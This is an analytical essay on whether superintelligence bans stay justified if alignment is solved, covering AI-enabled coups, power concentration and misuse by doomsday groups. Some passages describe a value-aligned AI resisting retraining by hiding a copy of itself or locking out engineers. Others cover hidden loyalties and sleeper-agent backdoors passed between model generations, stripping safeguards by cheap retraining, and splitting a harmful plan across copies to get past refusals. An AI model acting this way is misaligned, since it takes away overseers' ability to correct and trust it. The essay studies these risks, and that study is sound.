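# Arguments for banning superintelligence that hold even if alignment is solved

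## What is a superintelligence ban, and what does it mean to assume alignment is solved?

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to develop artificial superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The idea has led to a mass petition, a draft treaty and a bill in the United States Congress. Most supporters of a ban fear that a system this capable could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. They think nobody knows how to achieve alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what it is meant to do.

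If that fear were the only reason for a ban, the ban would be needed only until alignment was solved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives an example of how even prominent critics of AI treat alignment as the central solution, quoting one who wants to stop all development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Would any reason for a ban remain if somebody did solve it?

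Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence and worry that the interval might be short. An AGI that can do AI research could help build its own successor, which might lead to a substantially superhuman system within months or a few years. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to stop development earlier than its name suggests. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI takeover, want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can do AI research.

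### Three proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it. The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to describe what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The third proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026.

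The treaty and the bill both measure AI training by the number of elementary calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to produce a model.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What it forbids | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The petition | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Developing superintelligence, with no technical limits spelled out | On "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", plus "strong public buy-in" |
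| The draft treaty | AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Developing superintelligence, training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research that makes AI more capable | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially after decades |
| The US bill | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Building or deploying superintelligence; also a pause on systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Never, for superintelligence; the pause ends once a new federal department has its staff and clear rules |

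The definitions set quite different thresholds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks before the bill, covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI too. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported the bill's narrower wording, which appears in the table. The bill might not cover an AI that only equals people. It would ban an AI somewhat better than people at most things, though such an AI would fall well short of what the petition's signatories want to prohibit.

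The bill may also cover less capable systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to their users, so the list, read literally, would cover much existing AI. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for regulators to watch, which suggests a milder reading.

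Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit the computation used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Their ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is lower than the amount used to train some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Developers would need prior approval from inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller runs. Under the treaty, any unauthorised run that breaks these limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

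But a ceiling on computation alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take a tenth as many in a little over two years, and so fit under the ceiling. The treaty would therefore also restrict research. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. Like the rest of the treaty, they would depend on the United States and China to lead enforcement.

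Now suppose that somebody solves alignment tomorrow. What happens to each ban?

Solving alignment would largely meet the petition's first condition, or at least bring it within reach. It would do nothing to meet the second, because a technical result does not amount to public consent. The draft treaty would probably stay in force for years. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build it. Governments might add requirements about unemployment, power concentration and geopolitical instability. Either the United States or China could also block a loosening that the other wanted, because amendments need consensus on an Executive Council whose first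 members are those two countries.

The Sanders-Casar ban would continue until a later Congress repealed it, yet its sponsors defend a permanent ban mainly with an argument that would no longer apply if alignment were solved. Sanders asked the Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Casar likewise argues, in the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that Congress should ban AI too powerful to control. The same release also contains objections that would remain if alignment were solved. It warns that people could use AI to develop bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. Sanders also objects to leaving humanity's future "in the hands of a handful of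 Big Tech oligarchs", and an AI that obeyed those oligarchs perfectly would make that objection stronger.

### How the MIRI authors rank the dangers

Scher and colleagues state explicitly that their proposed halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". They also describe dangers from AI that remains a tool in human hands: automation that destabilises economies, new capabilities that tempt states to strike first, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and surveillance and propaganda that enable extreme concentrations of power. They write that these could bring unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity "can probably survive them". They consider it a greater and less reversible danger that AI could become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, which would plausibly lead to extinction. They add, in italics, that others may support a halt even if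 misalignment does not concern them.

Humanity could survive, however, and still live under a permanent dictatorship. Later in the same paper, they say that perhaps one to ten people would control an *aligned* superintelligence if a private company built it under present conditions, and that there would be few mechanisms to prevent permanent authoritarian lock-in. (Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change.) Anyone who cares about recovering from a catastrophe as well as living through it will put power concentration much closer to AI takeover than the ranking does.

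MIRI also claims less for a halt as a remedy for these other dangers. It calls a halt the only acceptable mitigation for misalignment, but describes it as an effective tool against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, and plenty of other tools exist for those. It also concedes that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. So a person who sets misalignment aside and still wants a ban has to prove more than MIRI does. They have to show both that aligned superintelligence is dangerous and that a ban is better than regulation, defensive technology, shared control and whatever else might work.

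Scher and colleagues say that even if alignment were solved quickly, world leaders would likely want years or longer to deal with power concentration, misuse and mass unemployment. This supports a delay, but it would support a permanent ban only if those problems turned out to have no acceptable solution, or if the solutions could never be trusted to last.

### Three things that "solved" could mean

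*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives the common definition of alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. The difference between intentions and values is important because what a person intends can be very far from what is good. The paper then raises the question "aligned to what?" Three answers matter for the case for a ban.

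An example shows how they differ. A ruler governs through a superintelligence that runs the police databases, the courts' paperwork and security robots. He orders it to arrest the leaders of the opposition.

Suppose first that the AI has *intent alignment*: it reliably does what the people controlling it want. It may point out that the arrests will cause riots, and it may ask whether he wants the families detained as well, but then it makes the arrests, quickly and without leaks. Nothing has gone wrong by the standards of alignment research, since the system understood the instruction, deceived nobody and would have stopped on command. Intent alignment removes the danger that an AI will seize power for itself, but it does nothing to reduce the danger that a person will use an AI to seize power.

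Solving alignment may even increase the risk of misuse. An unreliable AI is less useful for a coup, because the plotter can't be sure it will support him. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines a tradeoff in which, other things being equal, more alignment lowers the risk of an AI takeover and raises the expected risk of misuse. The paper notes that this tradeoff does not follow from the concept of alignment. If an AI is aligned to a target broad enough to include the interests of the people a ruler wants to arrest, better alignment need not help him.

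A broad target of this kind leads to *value alignment*, in which the AI acts on its own good values, even against the wishes of the people who control it. If the ruler gives it the same order, it refuses. The ruler then tells his engineers to retrain it until it complies. Its values give it a reason to resist retraining too, because it can foresee that the retrained version will make the arrests. So it hides a copy of itself, locks the engineers out, or warns the opposition.

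In this story most readers will be on the AI's side. But the same disposition would protect an AI whose values were slightly wrong, and its makers would discover the error only after they had lost the power to fix it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets those in charge correct it, shut it down and change its goals. A fully value-aligned AI may not be corrigible. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, identifies incorrigibility as a serious risk whenever an agent's values diverge from those of its stakeholders. It also points out that people's values conflict and change over time, so somebody has to combine them, and a system that gets this wrong could entrench values that people would otherwise have outgrown.

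Value alignment, then, prevents a person from ruling through a superintelligence, but it moves final decisions from people to a machine. If the machine's values are right, the outcome could be very good. There is still a danger that a mistake becomes permanent, and that humanity no longer controls its future, however well it is looked after. Value alignment also leaves open who chose the values, and with whose permission.

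The remaining possibility is an AI that accepts correction only from a *legitimate process*. It refuses the ruler's order to arrest his opponents because he has no warrant, and it refuses his order to retrain it because no legislature or court approved the change. If the proper bodies did approve a change, the AI would accept it, even a change to its current values. This design tries to combine the advantages of the other two, so that no single person can turn the AI into a private army and people can still repair their mistakes.

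Some of this thinking has already reached AI companies. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance that Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude. Anthropic says that two of the biggest risk factors for a global catastrophe are AI whose goals or values differ from those that more careful work would have given it, and AI that serves "some narrow class of people rather than humanity as a whole". It also hopes to end up in a good position to correct mistakes and wants Claude to help avoid illegitimate concentrations of power. An AI that met all of these aims would nearly fit the third meaning.

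The weak point is the word "legitimate". A more patient ruler could get his warrants if his party won an election, passed an emergency law that made the opposition a criminal organisation, and appointed judges who upheld it. If the AI checks only whether officials followed the procedure, it makes the arrests. If it decides that the law is a sham, it is acting on its own political judgement, and most of the worries about value alignment return. I doubt that any definition of legitimacy avoids this problem completely, though a good one could make the ruler's job far slower and more visible than it would be with an AI that simply obeyed him.

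Real systems could also fall between these types. *Misalignment or misuse?* discusses partial alignment, which might be enough to prevent a catastrophic takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. An AI could also be obedient enough to carry out one monstrous order, yet not aligned enough to make a takeover much less likely.

### A method that works still needs users

Solving alignment means finding a method, which protects people only if developers use it. This matters least for intent alignment, since almost every developer wants an AI that follows instructions. It matters far more for value alignment and for correction through a legitimate process. A ruler whose AI refuses to arrest his opponents has a strong reason to order a different one, so either kind of alignment restrains him only if nobody will build him an obedient AI of comparable power.

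*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition is likely to shift influence from those who do not prioritise accumulating power to those who do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if the system is aligned. An AI with scruples, or a developer who takes an extra year to instil them, could lose ground to a rival without any. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in roughly six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. The same gaps would limit how long a leader could spend on careful alignment before a less careful developer caught up.

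Two versions of the petition's demand differ on whether solving alignment could be enough. The Future of Life Institute asks for consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Stop the Race to Replace Humans' declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, asks for consensus that it "can be done" that way. Solving alignment could satisfy the second wording, but the first also requires confidence that the people who build superintelligence will use the solution. Both versions include "controllably", which seems to exclude a value-aligned AI that overrules its controllers, however good its reasons.

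Assuming alignment is solved also means assuming that AI systems are extremely reliable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that at large scale even rare failures can add up to substantial risk. If AI systems made a billion consequential decisions a day and got one in a million wrong, they would fail a thousand times a day.

The clearest way to test the remaining arguments is to assume that the alignment method works, its failures are negligible, and every developer adopts it. Any remaining harm must then have a cause other than a misaligned AI or a careless developer.

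### The arguments that remain

Grave problems that would persist even if AI reliably did what it was meant to do are *post-alignment problems*. Those who would ban superintelligence on such grounds have five main arguments:

- The people who control an aligned superintelligence could use it to take power and keep it permanently, because it could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal can bring down a dictator today.
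- If many people had access to superintelligence, a few of them could use obedient systems to cause mass death or destruction faster than anyone could build defences.
- People could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, with no coup and no disobedient machine, a process called gradual disempowerment.
- A society could use an aligned superintelligence to put a moral or political mistake into effect so thoroughly that nobody could ever undo it.
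- Nobody may have the right to impose so large a change on everyone without the public's consent, even if the change turned out to be safe.

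## Could the people who control an aligned superintelligence take permanent power?

Every ruler has needed soldiers and police to carry out his orders, officials to run his ministries, and workers to produce what he taxes. If enough of them refuse, he loses power, whatever his formal authority. An aligned superintelligence could do the work of all these people. If it has intent alignment, meaning that it reliably does what its controllers want, it would do that work for whoever gives the orders.

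### Why rulers have needed other people

The people nearest to a dictator are often the most dangerous to him. According to an article in Fortune (2026), some autocracies become more violent after they open their economies because party officials, military officers and other insiders fear that reform will bring in newcomers, such as business owners or opposition leaders, who will dilute their influence. Where these insiders are strong, a dictator who loses their support risks a coup, so he has to govern partly for their benefit.

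Ordinary subordinates can also decide whether a coup succeeds. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev planned an assault on the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha Group refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

An officer who is neither brave nor committed to democracy may still refuse an order because he doubts the plot will succeed and wants to stay off the losing side. So a ruler has to keep thousands of such people convinced that he will win and that they will do well if he does, which limits what he can ask of them.

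Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people's cooperation. Robots and drones would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. Software would replace officials who might resist an order or blow the whistle on it. AI workers could keep the economy running during a strike. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power. Forethought also expects something like the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its people prospered.

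People would still have to build and install the AI. During that period, the power to refuse a leader's orders would pass from soldiers and clerks to engineers, auditors and procurement officers. This second group is far smaller, and once AI systems can do AI research, the leader could manage without most of the engineers too.

Today even a secure dictatorship can end through a revolt, a coup, a foreign invasion or the dictator's death. AI soldiers and officials would protect a dictator from revolts and coups, and a large enough military lead over every other state would protect him from invasion. Forethought points out that coup leaders could also use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future, which would lock in a dictator's wishes even after he died. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours expects the process to reinforce itself, because people who gain power through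 AI would probably use their AI advantage to secure it.

### How AI could help a small group take over a country

Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. Conspirators have always had to recruit accomplices, any of whom could betray them, but someone with enough obedient AI could carry out a coup without telling anyone else the plan.

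The simplest mechanism is AI that is openly loyal to a leader, which could come about without anybody planning a dictatorship. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers while tensions with a rival power are rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The right rule would be hard to write even with plenty of time, because a head of state has legitimate authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal.

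A second mechanism is hidden loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. An executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass that loyalty to the next, and an army could eventually buy a system that has it. Researchers have already built crude "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. At the time of the study, though, putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent system would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

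Solving alignment would help someone who plans to take power using an AI with a hidden loyalty. A hidden loyalty is alignment to a person the users don't know about, so a reliable alignment method would make that loyalty reliable too. The same science might also help auditors, because people who can verify what an AI is aligned to can check for hidden loyalties. Forethought thinks detection will improve but might still fail. The auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and the company may not show them enough of the model or its training data.

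Exclusive access is the third mechanism. If everyone had AI of similar ability, rival groups could keep each other in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs could drive developers out, the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead, or a government could merge the leading projects in the name of security. Access could also narrow within each company. In 2025, companies needed to give many researchers access to their best models. Once AI does the research, a chief executive could shut out most of the staff on security grounds and keep unrestricted access himself on productivity grounds.

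These mechanisms reinforce each other. A president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and an executive with the best AI researchers could ask them to give AI systems a loyalty that no outsider can detect. A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening.

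The LessWrong essay *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power* describes a more mundane route than private drone armies. It starts from how much power the US President and the Chinese General Secretary already hold. Without AI, Stalin and Mao reached positions from which nobody could remove them. On this view, AI only has to give a leader enough extra help to reach such a position and stay there for good. He doesn't need most officials to support him actively. He can take one ambiguous step at a time, each of which an official would risk a career to resist, and by the time the pattern is clear it may be too late to resist.

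I find this version more plausible than most, because it asks so little of the technology at the start.

### How likely is it?

The abilities that would let a misaligned AI take over the world could let whoever controls an aligned one do the same. Torges (2026) starts from this premise in *Paths to extreme power concentration* and estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

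The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and has intent alignment, so it would not apply to a world where every powerful AI refused to serve a usurper. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. That includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then retires. The limit of 25 applies to the combined total when several leaders take power together. Torges excludes gradual disempowerment because nobody deliberately seizes power in it.

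Torges considers three kinds of actor: the leader of the most advanced autocracy, the leader of the most advanced democracy, and the heads of leading AI companies. Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two most likely routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, to which he assigns 2–10%. Autocracies currently lag in most respects, so they would have to catch up by stealing models, sabotaging competitors, making huge investments or putting AI to use faster. The democracies could respond with export controls, better security and investment of their own. Torges thinks autocracies would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive, because industrial capacity could then matter more.

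In the other of the two largest routes, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. They need each other because the politician commands the state and the company has the technology. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total, because a company has to get past its own government. Torges also includes a deal in which the leaders of the most powerful states divide control among themselves instead of fighting for it.

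Torges set a range for each route, using his gut estimates and a basic model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. He then added the midpoints of the ranges to get a total of 23%. Adding is reasonable because only one group can end up controlling the future, so the routes exclude each other. Using the midpoint is more questionable when a range is wide. The midpoint of 2–10% is 6%, but someone who thinks in multiples would choose the geometric mean, about 4.5%. If the top of every range were five times the bottom, as it is here, using the geometric mean would lower the total to about 17%. Torges says that the 23% could reasonably be a few points lower, and that less likely routes he left out might raise it to around 25%.

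A bigger uncertainty is whether one country would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else. Almost all the routes depend on this, because control of one country gives a ruler the world only if that country has such a lead. Torges puts the chance of this at about 70%. If the right figure were 35%, the total would fall from 23% by slightly less than half, because the deal between leading states does not depend on one country dominating the others. If that deal made up 3 of the 23 points (an invented figure, for illustration), the other 20 would shrink to 10 and the total would be 13%. If a decisive advantage were certain, the same calculation would give almost 32%.

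These are one person's judgements about events with no precedent, so there is no track record to check them against. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because it rests on the observable fact that governments have armies and companies don't. Still, the total is close to the figure that someone weighing a ban needs, which is the risk of going ahead with superintelligence once alignment is solved. Even 10% would be a very large risk to accept when nobody could reverse the outcome.

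### What could stop a seizure of power?

A company trying to take power would first have to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Torges and the LessWrong essay on executive power both make this point, and the essay argues that an AI company probably couldn't build up armed force, secretly or gradually, without the government noticing and stepping in. Forethought is less confident. Raising a private army used to take many people and a long time, so someone would reveal it. AI could design and manufacture weapons without human workers, and a company that already had a vast civilian industry of robots and factories could quickly convert it to military production. Much depends on whether the government can tell what the company has built. Factories and power stations are hard to hide, but the abilities of a model that only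 a few executives use are much easier to conceal.

Government oversight that lets the president inspect, direct or take over AI companies reduces the risk that a chief executive will take permanent power, but it increases the risk that a president will, and Torges already considers that risk larger. Nationalisation might not even remove the first risk, since the head of a nationalised laboratory could become a contender for power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot for how these risks could play out. A company that can refuse the state's demands limits the state's power, but the same independence worries people who fear companies.

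The essay on executive power argues that courts, legislatures and elections restrain a president less than most people assume, especially in an emergency. Courts often defer on national security, and cases take so long that a judge may rule against an action only after it is too late to undo it. Yet stable, wealthy democracies almost never have coups, so anyone who expects one now needs to explain why.

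The essay responds that seizures of power no longer look much like coups. Hitler, Putin and Erdoğan all undermined electoral systems by quasi-legal means, often while popular. The reassuring historical record is also short. Argentina was one of the world's richest countries before its long run of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. Finally, a rapid AI transition would weaken the expectations that restrain politicians. A president may hold back today partly because his opponents could govern next, but he may stop caring about that if he expects the transition to be over before the next election. He may also fear foreign rivals, or what a successor would do with the powers he has built up, and that fear can convince him that he has a duty to stay in office.

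The last of these answers seems the strongest, since it explains why a good record could stop being a reliable guide to the future. None of them makes a seizure of power inevitable. The essay acknowledges that democracies have survived threats to their existence with their institutions intact, though they usually faced an external enemy and expected normal politics to return.

Rival states are the main obstacle to control of the whole world. A ruler who wanted to dominate a nuclear power would first have to neutralise its weapons. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect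 espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, Torges's 70% is too high, and the halved figure is a better estimate of the risk.

But relying on nuclear deterrence is risky, because a state that fears it is about to lose its deterrent may be quick to attack in a crisis. Deterrence also protects tyrants from invasion. The essay on executive power suggests that competition between major powers could end in a standoff between two of them, and each might then have a ruler whom nobody could remove. Torges would not count this as control of humanity's future unless the two made a deal, so his 23% figure leaves out an outcome that would still be bad for the people living in either country.

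### Dividing control inside a company

A company can also make it harder for its own leaders to misuse its AI. Forethought suggests giving different teams control of different stages of development, having several people review all the code, and requiring more than one person's permission to use a model without safeguards. It insists that these rules bind the most senior executives, who are most able to demand exceptions. It also recommends strong, independent boards and ways for employees to keep some influence after AI could replace them. A determined leader could remove some of these measures, but they could still prevent a good share of attempts to seize power, because many people might try only if they had an easy opportunity.

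Anthropic is one example of how a leading developer can be formally controlled. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, can elect a majority of the board.

This arrangement divides control better than one founder holding a majority of the votes would. The executives don't choose most of the board, and trustees without stock have less personal financial reason to rush ahead. But the arrangement offers much less protection against a small group acting together. A few trustees, directors and senior executives would fit easily within Torges's limit of 25. The trust could, in principle, have the board dismiss an executive who abused the company's AI, if the board found out in time and people still obeyed it. A seizure of power would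 depend more on access controls, which determine who can retrain a model, than on the share structure, which determines who wins a vote.

Anthropic's arrangement shows how few people might hold formal control of a superintelligence built by a company like this one, even after its founders had deliberately given some control away. It doesn't suggest that anybody at Anthropic wants to rule. It also helps explain why Torges can think company leaders are less dangerous than presidents, since a government can overrule a company however the votes inside it are divided.

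### Would permanent rule by a few be a catastrophe?

If all of these checks fail and one person holds power that nobody can take away, most people would call it a catastrophe without further argument. A 2026 essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), instead gives a 90–99% probability of good to very good outcomes.

The case begins with three reasons why past rulers behaved so badly. Many lived in fear, because a deposed monarch and his family risked torture and death. Rulers were also badly informed, because their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. One Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Finally, rulers wanted things they could get only by taking them from others, as when Leopold II of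 Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems. Nobody could threaten him, the superintelligence would tell him the truth, and he could make all his subjects rich at little expense to himself. The essay argues that most people feel at least some goodwill towards others and behave better when they feel safe. It also argues that the ruler would become a better person over decades or centuries of reflection. On this account, "secure power probably purifies", and power has corrupted people because they had to compete for it.

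Part of this argument is persuasive. A lot of historical cruelty served a purpose that would disappear once a ruler had an aligned superintelligence. The optimistic case also doesn't need the ruler to become a much better person. If he cares about strangers slightly more than he wants them to suffer, he can tell the AI to give everyone a good life, and he needs to do nothing more.

Struggles for power favour people who want it badly and will do what it takes to get it, while those who would refuse to overthrow a government drop out early. The winner is therefore less likely to be kind than a person picked at random, who might well use absolute power kindly. The essay accepts that competition for power favours bad individuals and makes them worse. For the people most likely to gain control, it puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler, meaning someone extremely sadistic or lacking in empathy,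 at 1–10%. Combining this with Torges's 23% gives a low chance, roughly 0.2–2%, that a horrible person ends up in charge of everyone's future, but no later election could remove them.

The ruler would also have to become secure before security could improve him. At first he would face rival states, companies with their own AI, and colleagues who might turn on him, and he would be safe only once he had made them all harmless. During that period he would have the strongest reasons for cruelty and the least time for reflection. The essay allows that the transition might be bad but treats the harm as temporary, although any deaths would be permanent.

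Once an absolute ruler is safe, nothing compels him to make moral progress. People often change their minds because they are forced to, for example when they lose an argument in public or need help from someone they used to despise. He could avoid all such situations. Very rich people today are already physically safe, and plenty of them still care intensely about status and resent their critics. According to the essay, though, he would hear himself called a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask his AI whether the critics had a point. He would get a flattering answer only if he requested one, and he would remember doing so. But he could instead tell the AI to handle all complaints itself and bother him only with emergencies, as many busy, decent managers have told their staff to do.

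The ruler's AI adviser would also influence where his reflection led. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions in his beliefs might change him differently from one that encouraged him to study scripture, even if both were honest and obedient. According to the essay, most people would probably arrive at roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", a concern for everyone's welfare combined with respect for their freedom, with plenty of resources set aside for the ruler's own projects. This conclusion is suspiciously convenient, since it is close to what many people who write about superintelligence already believe.

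So the forecast of 90–99% looks too confident, although the essay makes a fair case that a comfortable dictatorship is more likely than a hellish one. Even some of the futures it would count as good involve a serious loss, because people would live under a ruler they did not choose and could not leave, however well he treated them. If he made a moral error, such as refusing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer, the people who saw the error could only ask him to reconsider.

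The essay tentatively recommends one-person rule as perhaps the least bad practical option, not as an ideal. It argues that the usual alternative, in which many people each control an AI that could invent new weapons or improve itself, is more dangerous because sooner or later one of them might be vicious enough to use it for mass destruction.

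## What harm could people do if many had access to superintelligence?

A superintelligence that does whatever its user wants will help people with harmful aims as readily as anyone else. If only a small group has it, they may end up ruling everyone else, but if millions of people have it, the danger is that a handful of them will use it to kill as many others as they can. Nearly all people who want to do this currently lack the skill.

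By the mid-1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult founded in 1987, had more than 10,000 recruits, some with expertise in science and technology. Its leaders at first only predicted the apocalypse, but after failing to win political power in 1990 they set out to cause it. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. The cult's attacks killed dozens, though by one historian's account police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

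Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses this history to argue that groups that want to end the world are more common than most people assume, but few have been competent. He worries that superintelligence would give them the competence they lack.

### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen assumes that superintelligence has arrived and can act in the physical world. In his example, a cultist asks it to design a pandemic virus and help release it. Nielsen spends much of his argument explaining why he doubts that an aligned AI would refuse, although several of today's commercial models have been trained to refuse such requests with some success.

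He begins by claiming that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm, and that nobody can gain the ability to do one without the other. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that is superb at biology will find cures, and in doing so will learn a lot about how to make diseases worse.

Somebody therefore has to add guardrails that stop the AI from sharing dangerous knowledge. Nielsen thinks plenty of developers will leave them out. Armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds knowledge from them, and so are many open-source groups and idealists who believe that an AI should pursue the truth wherever it leads. He also thinks an AI is far easier to build without guardrails. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal, and a developer can check progress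 towards it against the world. To design guardrails, people have to agree on which truths are too dangerous to share, and they keep changing their minds about that.

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap too, at least for models that anyone can download. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model, which made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

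Nielsen concludes from this that the danger is the power superintelligence confers, and that it matters little whether a person or an escaped machine uses it. He complains that people who find a robot rebellion implausible often dismiss the whole subject, even though they have rejected only one way that power could do harm.

Nielsen's claim about how easily developers could build an unrestricted AI is weaker than it looks. An AI that understands nature deeply won't necessarily do what a cultist asks. For that it also needs intent alignment, which is a separate engineering problem. Once engineers can make an AI reliably follow instructions, they can also teach it not to help with mass murder, and that is probably not the hardest instruction to teach. Getting every developer to include it would be much harder. Esvelt's result also applies only to people who have a copy of the model, since users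 who reach it through the developer's servers can't retrain it at will. But Nielsen's argument only requires that some copies have no guardrails, and some will if many developers can build a superintelligence or many people can download one.

The danger also depends heavily on the kind of alignment. Intent alignment alone would make a superintelligence more reliable at helping the cultist. If every superintelligence were value-aligned, it would refuse to help him, and most of the danger would disappear. Some would remain, because a user could divide a plan into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a different copy.

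### Does alignment research make this worse?

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment work brings the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began developing it in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence.

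He calls alignment "market-supplied safety", meaning that companies will pay for it because well-behaved products sell. Nobody makes money by preventing dangerous technologies from spreading, so too little of that work gets done. The products behave well while their underlying dangerous abilities keep growing unnoticed.

One technique's role in one product launch is weak evidence about alignment work in general, and Nielsen doesn't estimate how much time has been lost. But the point is directly relevant if alignment is solved, because companies have a commercial reason to hold back an AI they can't rely on. A solution would remove that reason, so superintelligence would probably spread faster. Whether this makes people less safe depends on whether defences and laws speed up too.

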